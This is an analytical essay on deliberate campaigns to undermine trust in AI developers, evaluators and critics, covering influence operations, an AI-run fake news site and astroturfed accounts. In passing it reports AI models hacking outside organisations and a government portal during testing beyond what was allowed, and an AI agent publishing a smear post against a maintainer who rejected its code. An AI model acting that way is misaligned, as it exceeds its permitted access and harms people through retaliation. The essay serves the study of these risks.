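# Deliberate attacks on public trust in AI developers and their cost to safety

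## What trust in AI developers does for safety, and what counts as an attack on it

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Governments and the public learn much of what they know about the dangers of these models from the developers and from the few outside researchers whom the developers allow to study the models. Safety therefore depends in part on trust, which means giving weight to statements or conduct that one cannot check. People who want to destroy that trust can publish a forged leak, which is a fabricated or altered document presented as secret material from inside an organisation. They can also invent or stage an AI failure and present it as real (a fabricated incident), or run a smear campaign, which is a sustained set of false or misleading attacks on the character or motives of a person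 or group.

### Why outsiders depend on the developers' word

Anyone can type questions into a chatbot, but nearly everything else that bears on its safety is on the company's own computers: the model, the logs of what it did, and the company's test results, including those from tests that went badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading companies, describes all this as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers, and adds that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer shows an assessor more, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes.

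A yearly index from Stanford University researchers roughly measures how much information AI companies volunteer. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year before. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index itself, since the researchers revised their indicators between the two editions, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. The revision less easily explains why Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

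Outsiders see least of what a model does when its developer uses it internally, for example to write research code or produce training data for the next model. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for such use. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law does not specify what developers must disclose about the deployments.

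Events in the summer of 2026 showed how far this dependence goes. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and discovered that its models had hacked three outside organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had known of any of them until the review, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). In Australia, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on June 18. The government agency concerned learned of it from OpenAI on September 10, almost three months later, according to the dates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

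Journalists, staff and evaluators are other channels. OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Anthropic admits its most powerful AI model hacked into three organisations* (2026). Evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer or in government that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a staff member at one evaluator, METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses.

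But evaluators, too, see only what the company agrees to show them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist deeper access on grounds of trade secrets and privacy. The only outside investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face had six days and was limited to seven questions agreed in advance.

### Trust and trustworthiness

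None of this means that people ought to trust AI companies. As the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." People need trust when they lack guarantees, so they will sometimes trust the wrong people. We therefore need to distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which means being honest, competent and reliable, whether or not others believe it.

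People's trust doesn't always match what deserves it. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine even though it deserved their trust; O'Neill discusses these cases together in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009). Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust, but their polls don't measure who is trustworthy. That is much harder to find out, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. O'Neill concludes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The proper aim is to trust those who deserve it and no one else.

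People judge a newsagent or a neighbour by repeated contact, but they need indirect evidence about a company they have never dealt with. O'Neill treats audit as one way of producing such evidence. Evaluators provide it for AI developers. A member of the public who cannot judge a developer's safety claims may still be able to judge whether a competent outsider with no stake in the answer has examined them. Losing trust in the evaluators is therefore a very different loss from losing trust in the companies.

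Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Katherine Hawley's example of someone who counts on a colleague to bring lunch. This is only reliance unless the colleague has committed to bringing it, in which case going hungry feels like a betrayal. A developer that has pledged to report serious faults has made a similar commitment, so a forged memo purporting to show that it broke the pledge probably does more harm than a forged memo about a clumsy product.

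### What counts as a reputational attack

If the aim is well-placed trust, a fall in trust is sometimes an improvement, and a useful definition of a reputational attack has to allow for that. A reputational attack is a deliberate attempt to lower trust in a person or organization by deception or intimidation. Accurate criticism is not an attack, however much it lowers trust. For example, the Reuters story about the German wiki hurt OpenAI's reputation but was not an attack.

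Four invented cases put some strain on the definition.

Suppose a rival company obtains a genuine memo in which a developer dismisses a failed safety test, and gives it to a newspaper purely to damage the developer. Despite the motive, this is not an attack, because readers learn something true and can better judge how much to trust the developer. It becomes an attack if the rival poses as a worried employee of the developer, because it then deceives people about where the memo came from. Even then, the memo is real evidence, and a regulator should not ignore it.

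An engineer might misread a log and tell the press, in good faith, that a model tried to copy itself out of the company. The false accusation may do as much harm as a forgery, but it is not an attack, because the engineer did not mean to deceive anyone. O'Neill similarly distinguishes deceivers from a passer-by who honestly gives a stranger the wrong directions. The many people who share a forged leak because they believe it are not attackers either, since the forger has deceived them too.

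Quoting a genuine document misleadingly is an attack if it is done to deceive. Suppose an executive writes, "We should skip this test if the regulator agrees that it is redundant," and a campaigner publishes only the first five words so that readers will think the executive set no condition. The words are authentic, but the campaigner has deceived readers. If the campaigner left out the condition through carelessness, it is an honest mistake. The definition's weakness is that outsiders often can't establish intent, so anyone who calls something an attack should explain how they established it.

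The paid campaign that says only true things is the hardest of the four, and I would expect reasonable people to split on it.

Whether a paid campaign counts as an attack depends on whether the audience can see that it was paid for. O'Neill counts people who hide their conflicts of interest as deceivers. A labelled advertisement full of true statements is ordinary lobbying, but eighty paid people who make the same statements while appearing independent mislead the audience about how many people hold the view and why. This is astroturfing, which means disguising a sponsored message as the spontaneous view of ordinary people or independent journalists.

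*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a recent Model Republic investigation, describes something close to a current example. It reports that more than 80 influencers on X were likely paid by campaigns promoting articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who warn of catastrophe. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement. Under the definition, the labelled post is lobbying, while the unlabelled ones are attacks to the extent that their sponsors meant to lower trust in the people the posts mocked.

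Not all intimidation is a reputational attack. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive and then threatened to kill everyone at the company's headquarters. This was a grave crime, but nothing suggests that the man was trying to change anyone's mind about whether OpenAI tells the truth. Threats that push an evaluator into withdrawing a sound finding would be a reputational attack, because the public would then think the finding was a mistake.

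### Who might attack, and whom

Rival states have a motive to attack trust in foreign AI companies, because AI is a strategic industry and doubts about a company slow it down. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI described accounts of Chinese origin that stirred up opposition to American data centres, and a connected network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* compares the targeting of the company to earlier Chinese operations against rare-earth firms that were trying to reduce dependence on China.

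Extortionists need only a plausible threat to demand money. Hackread's *New Cybercrime Group 0APT Accused of Faking Hundreds of Breach Claims* describes a group that claimed to have broken into hundreds of companies. Researchers at the security firm GuidePoint concluded that the group was probably bluffing, in the hope that some companies would pay for the return of data it had never stolen. AI companies face similar claims. When a seller on a criminal forum advertised 20 million OpenAI credentials, OpenAI found no evidence of a breach. SecurityWeek notes that claims on that forum often turn out to be false or exaggerated.

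Competitors gain customers when a rival looks reckless. Industry lobbies gain when people calling for regulation seem irrational or paid for their views. Some opponents of AI may believe that faking a disaster now would prevent a real one later. Investors who have bet against a company's shares profit when other investors believe bad news about it, whether or not the news is true. All of these people can pursue their interests honestly, and most presumably do, so a motive alone is not evidence of an attack.

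An attack can target anyone whose statements about AI people trust, such as a company, its staff, an independent evaluator, a government testing institute, or an advocate for regulation. If a smear discredits a developer, the public can still turn to an evaluator, but if the evaluator is discredited, people lose one way to tell an honest developer from a dishonest one. That helps a company with something to hide, and it leaves a falsely accused company without an evaluator who could have cleared it.

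Exposing an attack also risks casting suspicion on people with sincere concerns. The Chinese accounts had drawn on existing worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centres, which many Americans hold for their own reasons. E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* predicted that the findings would fuel claims of foreign meddling in that debate. A covert operator's statement is part of an attack only because of the operator's conduct, since a worried resident could say the same thing.

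### How suspicion weakens a true warning

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows what an attacker can gain without changing anything a developer does.

Suppose listeners think a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault. They expect the developer to announce the fault 90% of the time if it is real, and to announce one by mistake or invention 5% of the time if there is none. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the fault, and developers would announce it in 90 of them. Developers would also announce a fault in 45 of the other 900. So 90 of the 135 announcements would be true, and an announcement should raise listeners' belief in the fault from 10% to 67%.

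Now let a campaign persuade the same listeners that the developer invents dangers for publicity, and would announce a non-existent fault with probability 0.45. The 90 true announcements are now hidden among 405 expected false ones:

P(fault | announcement) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45) = 0.09 / 0.495 ≈ 18%

The ratio between the two probabilities of an announcement has fallen from 18 to 2, although the fault and the developer's honesty are the same. The announcement's strength as evidence depends entirely on that ratio. Even a small shift can do harm, since raising the suspected rate of false alarms from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers belief to 50%.

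Suppose instead that an accusation of cover-ups leaves listeners' estimate of the false-alarm rate at 0.05 but leads them to think that the developer would admit a real fault with a probability of only 0.3. The damage then comes mostly when the developer says nothing.

| What listeners think of the developer | Belief in a fault after an announcement | Belief in a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|
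| Candid (0.9 if real, 0.05 if not) | 67% | 1.2% |
| Invents dangers for publicity (0.9, 0.45) | 18% | 2.0% |
| Hides faults (0.3, 0.05) | 40% | 7.6% |

Brennan (2026), in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*, reported a real case of the suspicion about publicity, an Irish academic's response to a warning from Anthropic in June 2026. Nothing marks that response as an attack, and it might be correct. If a developer raises false alarms 45% of the time, then 18% is the right probability to give its warning, and listeners who give it 67% are gullible. O'Neill mentions both the shepherd boy who cried wolf and Cassandra, the prophetess who told the truth and was not believed. The arithmetic is the same for both, but only the boy had earned distrust by raising false alarms.

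Real listeners don't reason with explicit numbers like these, and an announcement seldom arrives without other evidence. If a developer attaches logs or lets an evaluator reproduce the fault, its reputation matters less, so suspicion does the most damage when nobody can check the claim. Charnock and colleagues argue that past disclosures also help, because outsiders can test later claims against them.

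### From attack to safety cost

An attack on trust makes AI more dangerous only if several things happen in sequence. The message has to reach people whose trust matters for safety, and they have to believe it. The belief has to make them give less weight to what the developer or evaluator says. That loss of trust then has to weaken something that protects people, such as a regulator's response to a warning or a company's willingness to report an accident.

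No study has followed the whole chain. It can break at any step, and it often breaks early. OpenAI put the false claims about ChatGPT users' data in the lowest category of a scale for how far influence operations spread, because most posts drew little or no engagement and no account with a large genuine following picked them up. OpenAI was both the target and the investigator, so its account deserves some caution, but a company seeking sympathy would be unlikely to play down an attack on itself.

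A message that spreads may still not convince people. Even if it does, trust may not fall much, because people who already thought the worst of a company have little trust left to lose. The link between lost trust and reduced safety is the least certain. O'Neill observes that people go on calling the police and taking medicines while telling pollsters that they trust neither. A law that requires developers to report accidents works even when the public distrusts them. Distrust may even lead legislators to require developers to give outsiders access they now refuse, so that outsiders depend less on anyone's word. But if people also distrust the evaluators who would use that access, the evaluators' findings will persuade few of them.

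## Documented covert campaigns against AI companies, safety researchers and critics

### False claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data

In late 2025, a set of accounts on X began posting similar complaints that someone had obtained the poster's ChatGPT data and that the poster's life had suffered as a result. The fullest description of this campaign is in OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. OpenAI calls the claims entirely false and tentatively traces the accounts to operators in China.

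The evidence comes from a group of ChatGPT users whose prompts OpenAI could read. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs, and asked for short English comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. One user described the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Other prompts asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioning, in the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI named this cluster "Tech and Tariffs" and concluded that it probably served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

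None of the accounts complaining about stolen data appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine and relied on their behaviour on X. One reposted a "Tech and Tariffs" post about alleged hacking of mobile networks by American intelligence agencies. On another occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it, and all looked fake. They were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had posted only a few times. X appears to have suspended them all without prompting from OpenAI.

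This is good evidence that the accounts were fake and decent evidence that someone ran the two groups together. It is weaker evidence of who that was, since a commercial operator of fake accounts can serve several clients at once. OpenAI also found that one account had shared images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but it says this overlap is not conclusive.

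Attributing the data-theft story to China requires judging that the ChatGPT users worked for Chinese state interests, that the X accounts posting their material formed one network, and that the accounts complaining about stolen data belonged to that network. OpenAI calls such judgements "likely" but gives no numbers. If each judgement has an 80% chance of being correct and the three are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 51%.

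OpenAI rated the operation Category One on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, published the scale in 2020. It lets investigators compare operations by how far they have spread, when nobody can yet measure their effect on opinion.

| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform, in the community where it started |
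| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its starting communities |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its message uncritically |
| Five | Celebrities or other people with very large followings amplify it |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence |

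A single credulous journalist can lift an operation from the bottom of this scale to Category Four, but OpenAI found no sign of the data-theft story outside X.

### The data-centre campaign and the worry about sincere critics

A second cluster of ChatGPT users, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", campaigned against data centres. OpenAI thinks they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The message was that data centres push up the price and ordinary households pay for it. Likely fake accounts then posted the material on X with links to genuine news stories on the subject, so the deception was mainly about who was posting.

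The operators had larger plans than these posts suggest. A work report they uploaded to ChatGPT for polishing described long-lived personas with believable daily lives, tests of different topics and audiences, paid advertising on Facebook, and backup accounts in case the platform noticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that neither campaign appeared effective.

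OpenAI compares its treatment to that of Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian mining company. In 2022 a pro-China network known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts, some posing as worried Texans, to attack Lynas over a processing plant it planned to build in Texas. The network later targeted Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth after announcements of new North American production. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the security firm Mandiant concluded that the network aimed to damage companies challenging China's dominance in rare earths.

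The Lynas campaign makes OpenAI's claim more plausible because it shows that Chinese operators do attack individual foreign companies in industries that Beijing considers strategic. OpenAI adds that China's five-year plan had named rare earths as a priority before that campaign, and that party leaders had made AI one shortly before the accounts targeted ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, since a five-year plan names many industries. The Lynas case is also better supported in one respect, because two organisations investigated it and neither was the target.

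OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team wrote the June report, and outsiders can't see the prompts behind it. They can look at the X posts in the screenshots, but they have to trust OpenAI about the link to China and its statement that no ChatGPT data leaked. OpenAI also needs data centres, so it benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. However, the team guarded against that impression by stating that the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion.

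Some coverage was less careful. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) says the accounts fuelled the opposition, but the article says only that they tried to. It also notes that OpenAI's claims echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was more careful. In remarks carried by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, he accused Beijing of exploiting American openness but acknowledged that there were legitimate questions about data centres and that Americans deserved answers.

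In the same month, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved what The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes as the first permanent city ban on data centres in the country, with 86% in favour. A few fake accounts with almost no readers are very unlikely to have influenced that result. The Chinese campaign was real, but it is a mistake to cite it to explain away such a vote.

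In an article on AI and "the new McCarthyism", the newsletter Nonzero examined the posts of Nathan Leamer, who directs the industry-backed advocacy group Build American AI, and concluded that part of his job was apparently to portray influential AI critics negatively. The group has also paid for a campaign to raise alarm about China, as the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* in May 2026 after being offered a part in it. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat to Americans, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist who is writing a book on the AI industry.

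People who have no hidden sponsor can also be suspected of having one. When Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the message drew more than 100 million views on X in a day. Obsolete reports that conspiracy theories followed, even though Coxon had written that it was not a marketing stunt. Obsolete argues that no astroturf campaign could get that many views, because otherwise the industry would have a much better image. That argument is reasonable in this case, but it doesn't help a sincere person whose post reaches only 200 people.

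### A news site without reporters

The best-documented covert attack on AI's critics came from inside the United States. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, received an email from a Michael Chen, who claimed to be a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and wanted comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email was odd because it gave the full title of an article that supposedly had not been written yet, framed the subject in a loaded way, and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed it on to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic.

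Acutus went online on December 29, 2025, and had published 94 articles in under four months. The site listed no bylines, masthead or named editors. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, another 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written.

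Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston has better evidence. The site sent the code for its editing interface to every visitor's browser. That code included a field for background information that the AI should use "when generating questions and writing the story", a field of suggested questions for "the AI interviewer", and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". A public database on the same site recorded how the operators had handled each article. In the median case, they worked through all the automated reviewer's objections in 44 seconds and published 10 seconds later. They published 42 of the 94 articles even though the reviewer's overall verdict was still that the piece needed revision.

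Michael Chen, who could not speak by phone, was therefore almost certainly software that collected quotations from real people. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, had answered an approach from Acutus and then told LinkedIn followers that it was a pleasure to help a group of independent journalists.

Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. By Johnston's count, more than a third of the site's output read like paid advocacy, and the beneficiaries included drug manufacturers, cryptocurrency firms, estate agents' trade groups and several Republican candidates for the Senate. The articles on AI criticised states that regulate it, disparaged Anthropic, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and grassroots organisers for the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* is an account by one target,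 PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. PauseAI had also received an email from Michael Chen, this one about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

One article shows how such a site can hurt somebody without having readers. John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI risk, had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. Acutus reported this, then named the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast, and emailed each one to ask whether it would keep working with him. According to the article, one client indicated privately that it had stopped working with Sherman. Nobody has established that the email was the reason, or even that the client existed as described. But a message to a dozen customers from an apparent news organisation could clearly cost a small business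 money, and the site's view counts would not reflect that harm.

Acutus failed as a publication. Johnston found only four posts on X that had ever linked to it. In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that almost nobody had read the site before it was exposed, and that it was still online but had published nothing since.

### Who was behind Acutus

According to Johnston's headline, OpenAI's super PAC appeared to be funding the site. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. This one, Leading the Future, campaigns against much state regulation of AI, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The connection between Acutus and OpenAI depends on several links, some stronger than others.

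| Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus and the PR firm Novus Public Affairs | Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the four X posts linking to the site. Acutus quoted Hynes as a source, and its articles favoured Novus clients | Strong inference |
| Novus and the consultancy Targeted Victory | Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client on its own website | Documented |
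| Targeted Victory and Leading the Future | Zac Moffatt co-founded the consultancy and helps run the super PAC | Documented |
| Leading the Future and Acutus | The super PAC acknowledged that a vendor of its own seemed to have used the platform | Partly admitted; it denies having known |
| OpenAI and Acutus | Brockman gave money to the super PAC, and an OpenAI executive advised on setting it up | Inference only |

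On the third link, Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Moffatt runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative. Build American AI, the group that paid for the influencers, is Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit and is run by Leamer, a former vice president at Targeted Victory.

Johnston presents the last step as a guess, prefacing it with "If I'm right". In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore calls the connections to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions before publication. PauseAI was less cautious, describing a smear campaign that appeared to lead to OpenAI.

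Leading the Future replied that it had not known of Acutus before the article and did not use it. It added that a third-party vendor appeared to have used the platform without the super PAC's knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor. The denial is unusual because it adds evidence for a connection that Johnston had inferred from client lists and retweets. In its statement, the super PAC did not say what the vendor used Acutus for or whether the super PAC's money paid for it.

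The site's range of subjects would also make sense if a PR firm had built a cheap system for producing articles and used it for any client that hired it, including AI companies' political allies. In that case, perhaps nobody at OpenAI had heard of Acutus. This explanation seems at least as likely as a plan that began with the super PAC.

Johnston has a stake in the matter too. The Midas Project exists to criticise AI companies, and an anonymous account on X had been attacking Johnston personally before the investigation. So the two most detailed investigations of covert campaigns in this field, OpenAI's and Johnston's, both come from targets. Johnston's evidence was easier for a sceptic to check, because anyone with a browser could have looked up Acutus's code and database, whereas only OpenAI can read the prompts of its Chinese users.

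### Accounts that mocked critics and accounts that posed as them

In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", ridiculed people who worry about AI, and the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them.

Obsolete quotes violent and strange posts from the second account. One answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". Another compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their body parts. The account called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. It posted the rifle picture two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. People associated with the super PAC had blamed the attack on this kind of language, though the timing is not evidence that the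 attacker saw the post.

Days after OpenAI published a statement condemning astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several of the anonymous accounts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. This is the best-attributed case because the accused party confirmed the central fact. It was also the second time in about two months that a contractor to the same political network had deceived the public.

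The mockery was ordinary astroturfing, but impersonation also plants false evidence about what the critics are like. Someone who meets "John Doomer" and remembers the rifle gets a false impression of people who worry about AI, and may apply it to the next evaluator who reports a dangerous result. The real advocates can't easily undo this, because they would have to show that a stranger who claims to agree with them doesn't.

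It is unclear how many people saw the accounts. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reports that almost everyone who amplified the material was affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto and an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon. It adds that the posts included memes using pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. Its summary is hostile, and the phrase "false-flag calls for violence" goes further than the posts that Obsolete quotes, which relish violence but don't quite call for it. A call for violence would put the operation in Category Six of the Breakout Scale, however few people had read it. Without one, the operation belongs near the bottom of the scale, because the accounts circulated mostly among their sponsor's affiliates.

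OpenAI stated on June 1 that it does not direct the super PAC Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that the Brockmans, who gave $25 million, had acted in a personal capacity. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Transformer that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received funding from OpenAI.

Leamer had given a different account in a text message to Transformer on May 3, writing that the project had four funders, of which "OpenAI is just one". Leamer later added that the corporate funders "all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto. Perhaps Leamer thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, in which case the text and the denials are both sincere. Even so, the head of the group whose vendor ran the accounts contradicted OpenAI on whether it was a funder.

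Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also advised on setting up the super PAC but says that this involvement ended. Obsolete concludes that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation by any means and to work through intermediaries so that they can deny involvement in the dirty work. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm a16z, gave $25 million each, and Leading the Future has often taken their firm's side. OpenAI endorsed a fairly strong Illinois bill, SB 315, that an a16z-backed group opposed. Plagiarism Today sensibly observes that the chain of super PACs, consultancies and PR firms lets funders claim ignorance, and that they may sometimes be telling the truth.

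Whoever gave the orders, the clearest damage on record from the campaign, which was supposed to lower trust in the industry's critics, is to trust in OpenAI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, one of them told Transformer, and some welcomed the June statement because they could show it to congressional staff. Most of the damage came from accurate reporting, since the accounts were real and the vendor's role in them is admitted.

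### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Calvin and Johnston had both dealt with OpenAI before. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. As part of its defence, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Calvin wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to Calvin's home at dinner time, and that it demanded private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then advocating for SB 53, the California safety law, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

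To explain the company's demands, Kwon said publicly that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own benefit and that several organisations had sided with Musk against the restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these organisations and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He described demanding documents from third parties as an ordinary part of a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project both said they had received no money from Musk.

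The explanation fits Encode better than it fits the Midas Project. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, so opposing lawyers would naturally ask about its backers. The Midas Project had only criticised the restructuring from outside. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great.

It is doubtful that the subpoenas were a reputational attack. OpenAI sent them under its own name, through a court that could have narrowed them, and it is fair to ask who pays an advocate. They would count as an attack if OpenAI had known that the groups had no tie to Musk and had wanted the public to think otherwise, but nobody has produced evidence of that. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small organisation that has to hire lawyers and search its messages has less time for its work, and people who might confide in it, such as employees of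 AI companies, now have a reason to wonder who will read what they write.

### An attack that nobody may have ordered

In February 2026 an AI agent operating under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for every contribution. The agent then looked up his record as a programmer and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI, hypocrisy and a wish to protect his own little domain.

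Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent later posted an apology. Its owner came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied having told it to write the attack. Outsiders cannot confirm the denial, and someone who had ordered the post would have a strong motive to say the same.

If the owner's account is right, the case differs from the usual smear, in which somebody wants the target discredited and pays for it. It was also tiny by political standards, but it is one of the few cases with any evidence of how readers respond. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had come across the agent's post before his own. This is the target's own impression of a self-selected group, but it suggests that a machine can, at almost no cost, write a character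 attack good enough to persuade some strangers about someone they had never heard of.

### Why the known cases reached so few people

Some researchers expect much worse. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues described groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they write, and adjust it to people's responses. Such a swarm would avoid the repeated text that exposed older networks of fake accounts, and it could make a fringe opinion look like the settled view of a whole community.

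The campaigns found so far were poorly hidden or reached few people. The accounts complaining about stolen ChatGPT data repeated variations of one story and had few or no followers. Acutus exposed its inner workings to every visitor. Fortune (2026) reports that in a separate operation, Russian users of ChatGPT promoted a purported think tank, the Burke Institute, through made-up people whose posts received few views.

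One explanation is that gaining an audience's trust is harder than producing content. ChatGPT gave the Chinese operators fluent English and comic strips on demand, but hardly anyone responded to their posts, and an AI model can't supply an audience that trusts the speaker. It is easier to pay people who already have one, as the influencer campaigns did. If this is right, the immediate danger to trust comes less from swarms of AI agents than from undisclosed payments to people the public already follows. Schroeder and colleagues could reply that persistent agents with memory will eventually build audiences of their own, as the Chinese operators planned in their work report to do by hand. Models have improved a great deal since those accounts opened, so the accounts' failure is weak evidence about what a competent operator could do now.

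A second explanation is that investigators are more likely to catch clumsy campaigns. Calvin forwarded the Michael Chen email because it looked wrong; a better email would have got an answer, and Acutus might still be publishing. If there were 15 clumsy campaigns and 5 skilful ones, and investigators exposed 60% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilful ones, they would find an average of 9 clumsy campaigns and 0.5 skilful ones. About 95% of the known campaigns would then be clumsy, compared with 75% of all campaigns. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Plagiarism Today notes that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, now tracks more than 3,700 sites of AI-generated spam, up from 277 in June 2023. Few of those sites have had anyone search their source code to find out who owns them.

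It is unlikely that many huge campaigns have gone entirely unnoticed, because a false story about an AI company that reached tens of millions of people would attract journalists, and the company would loudly deny it. The sponsor of a campaign could more easily go unnoticed. People may have watched a paid video, or argued with "John Doomer", and assumed they were seeing ordinary opinion.

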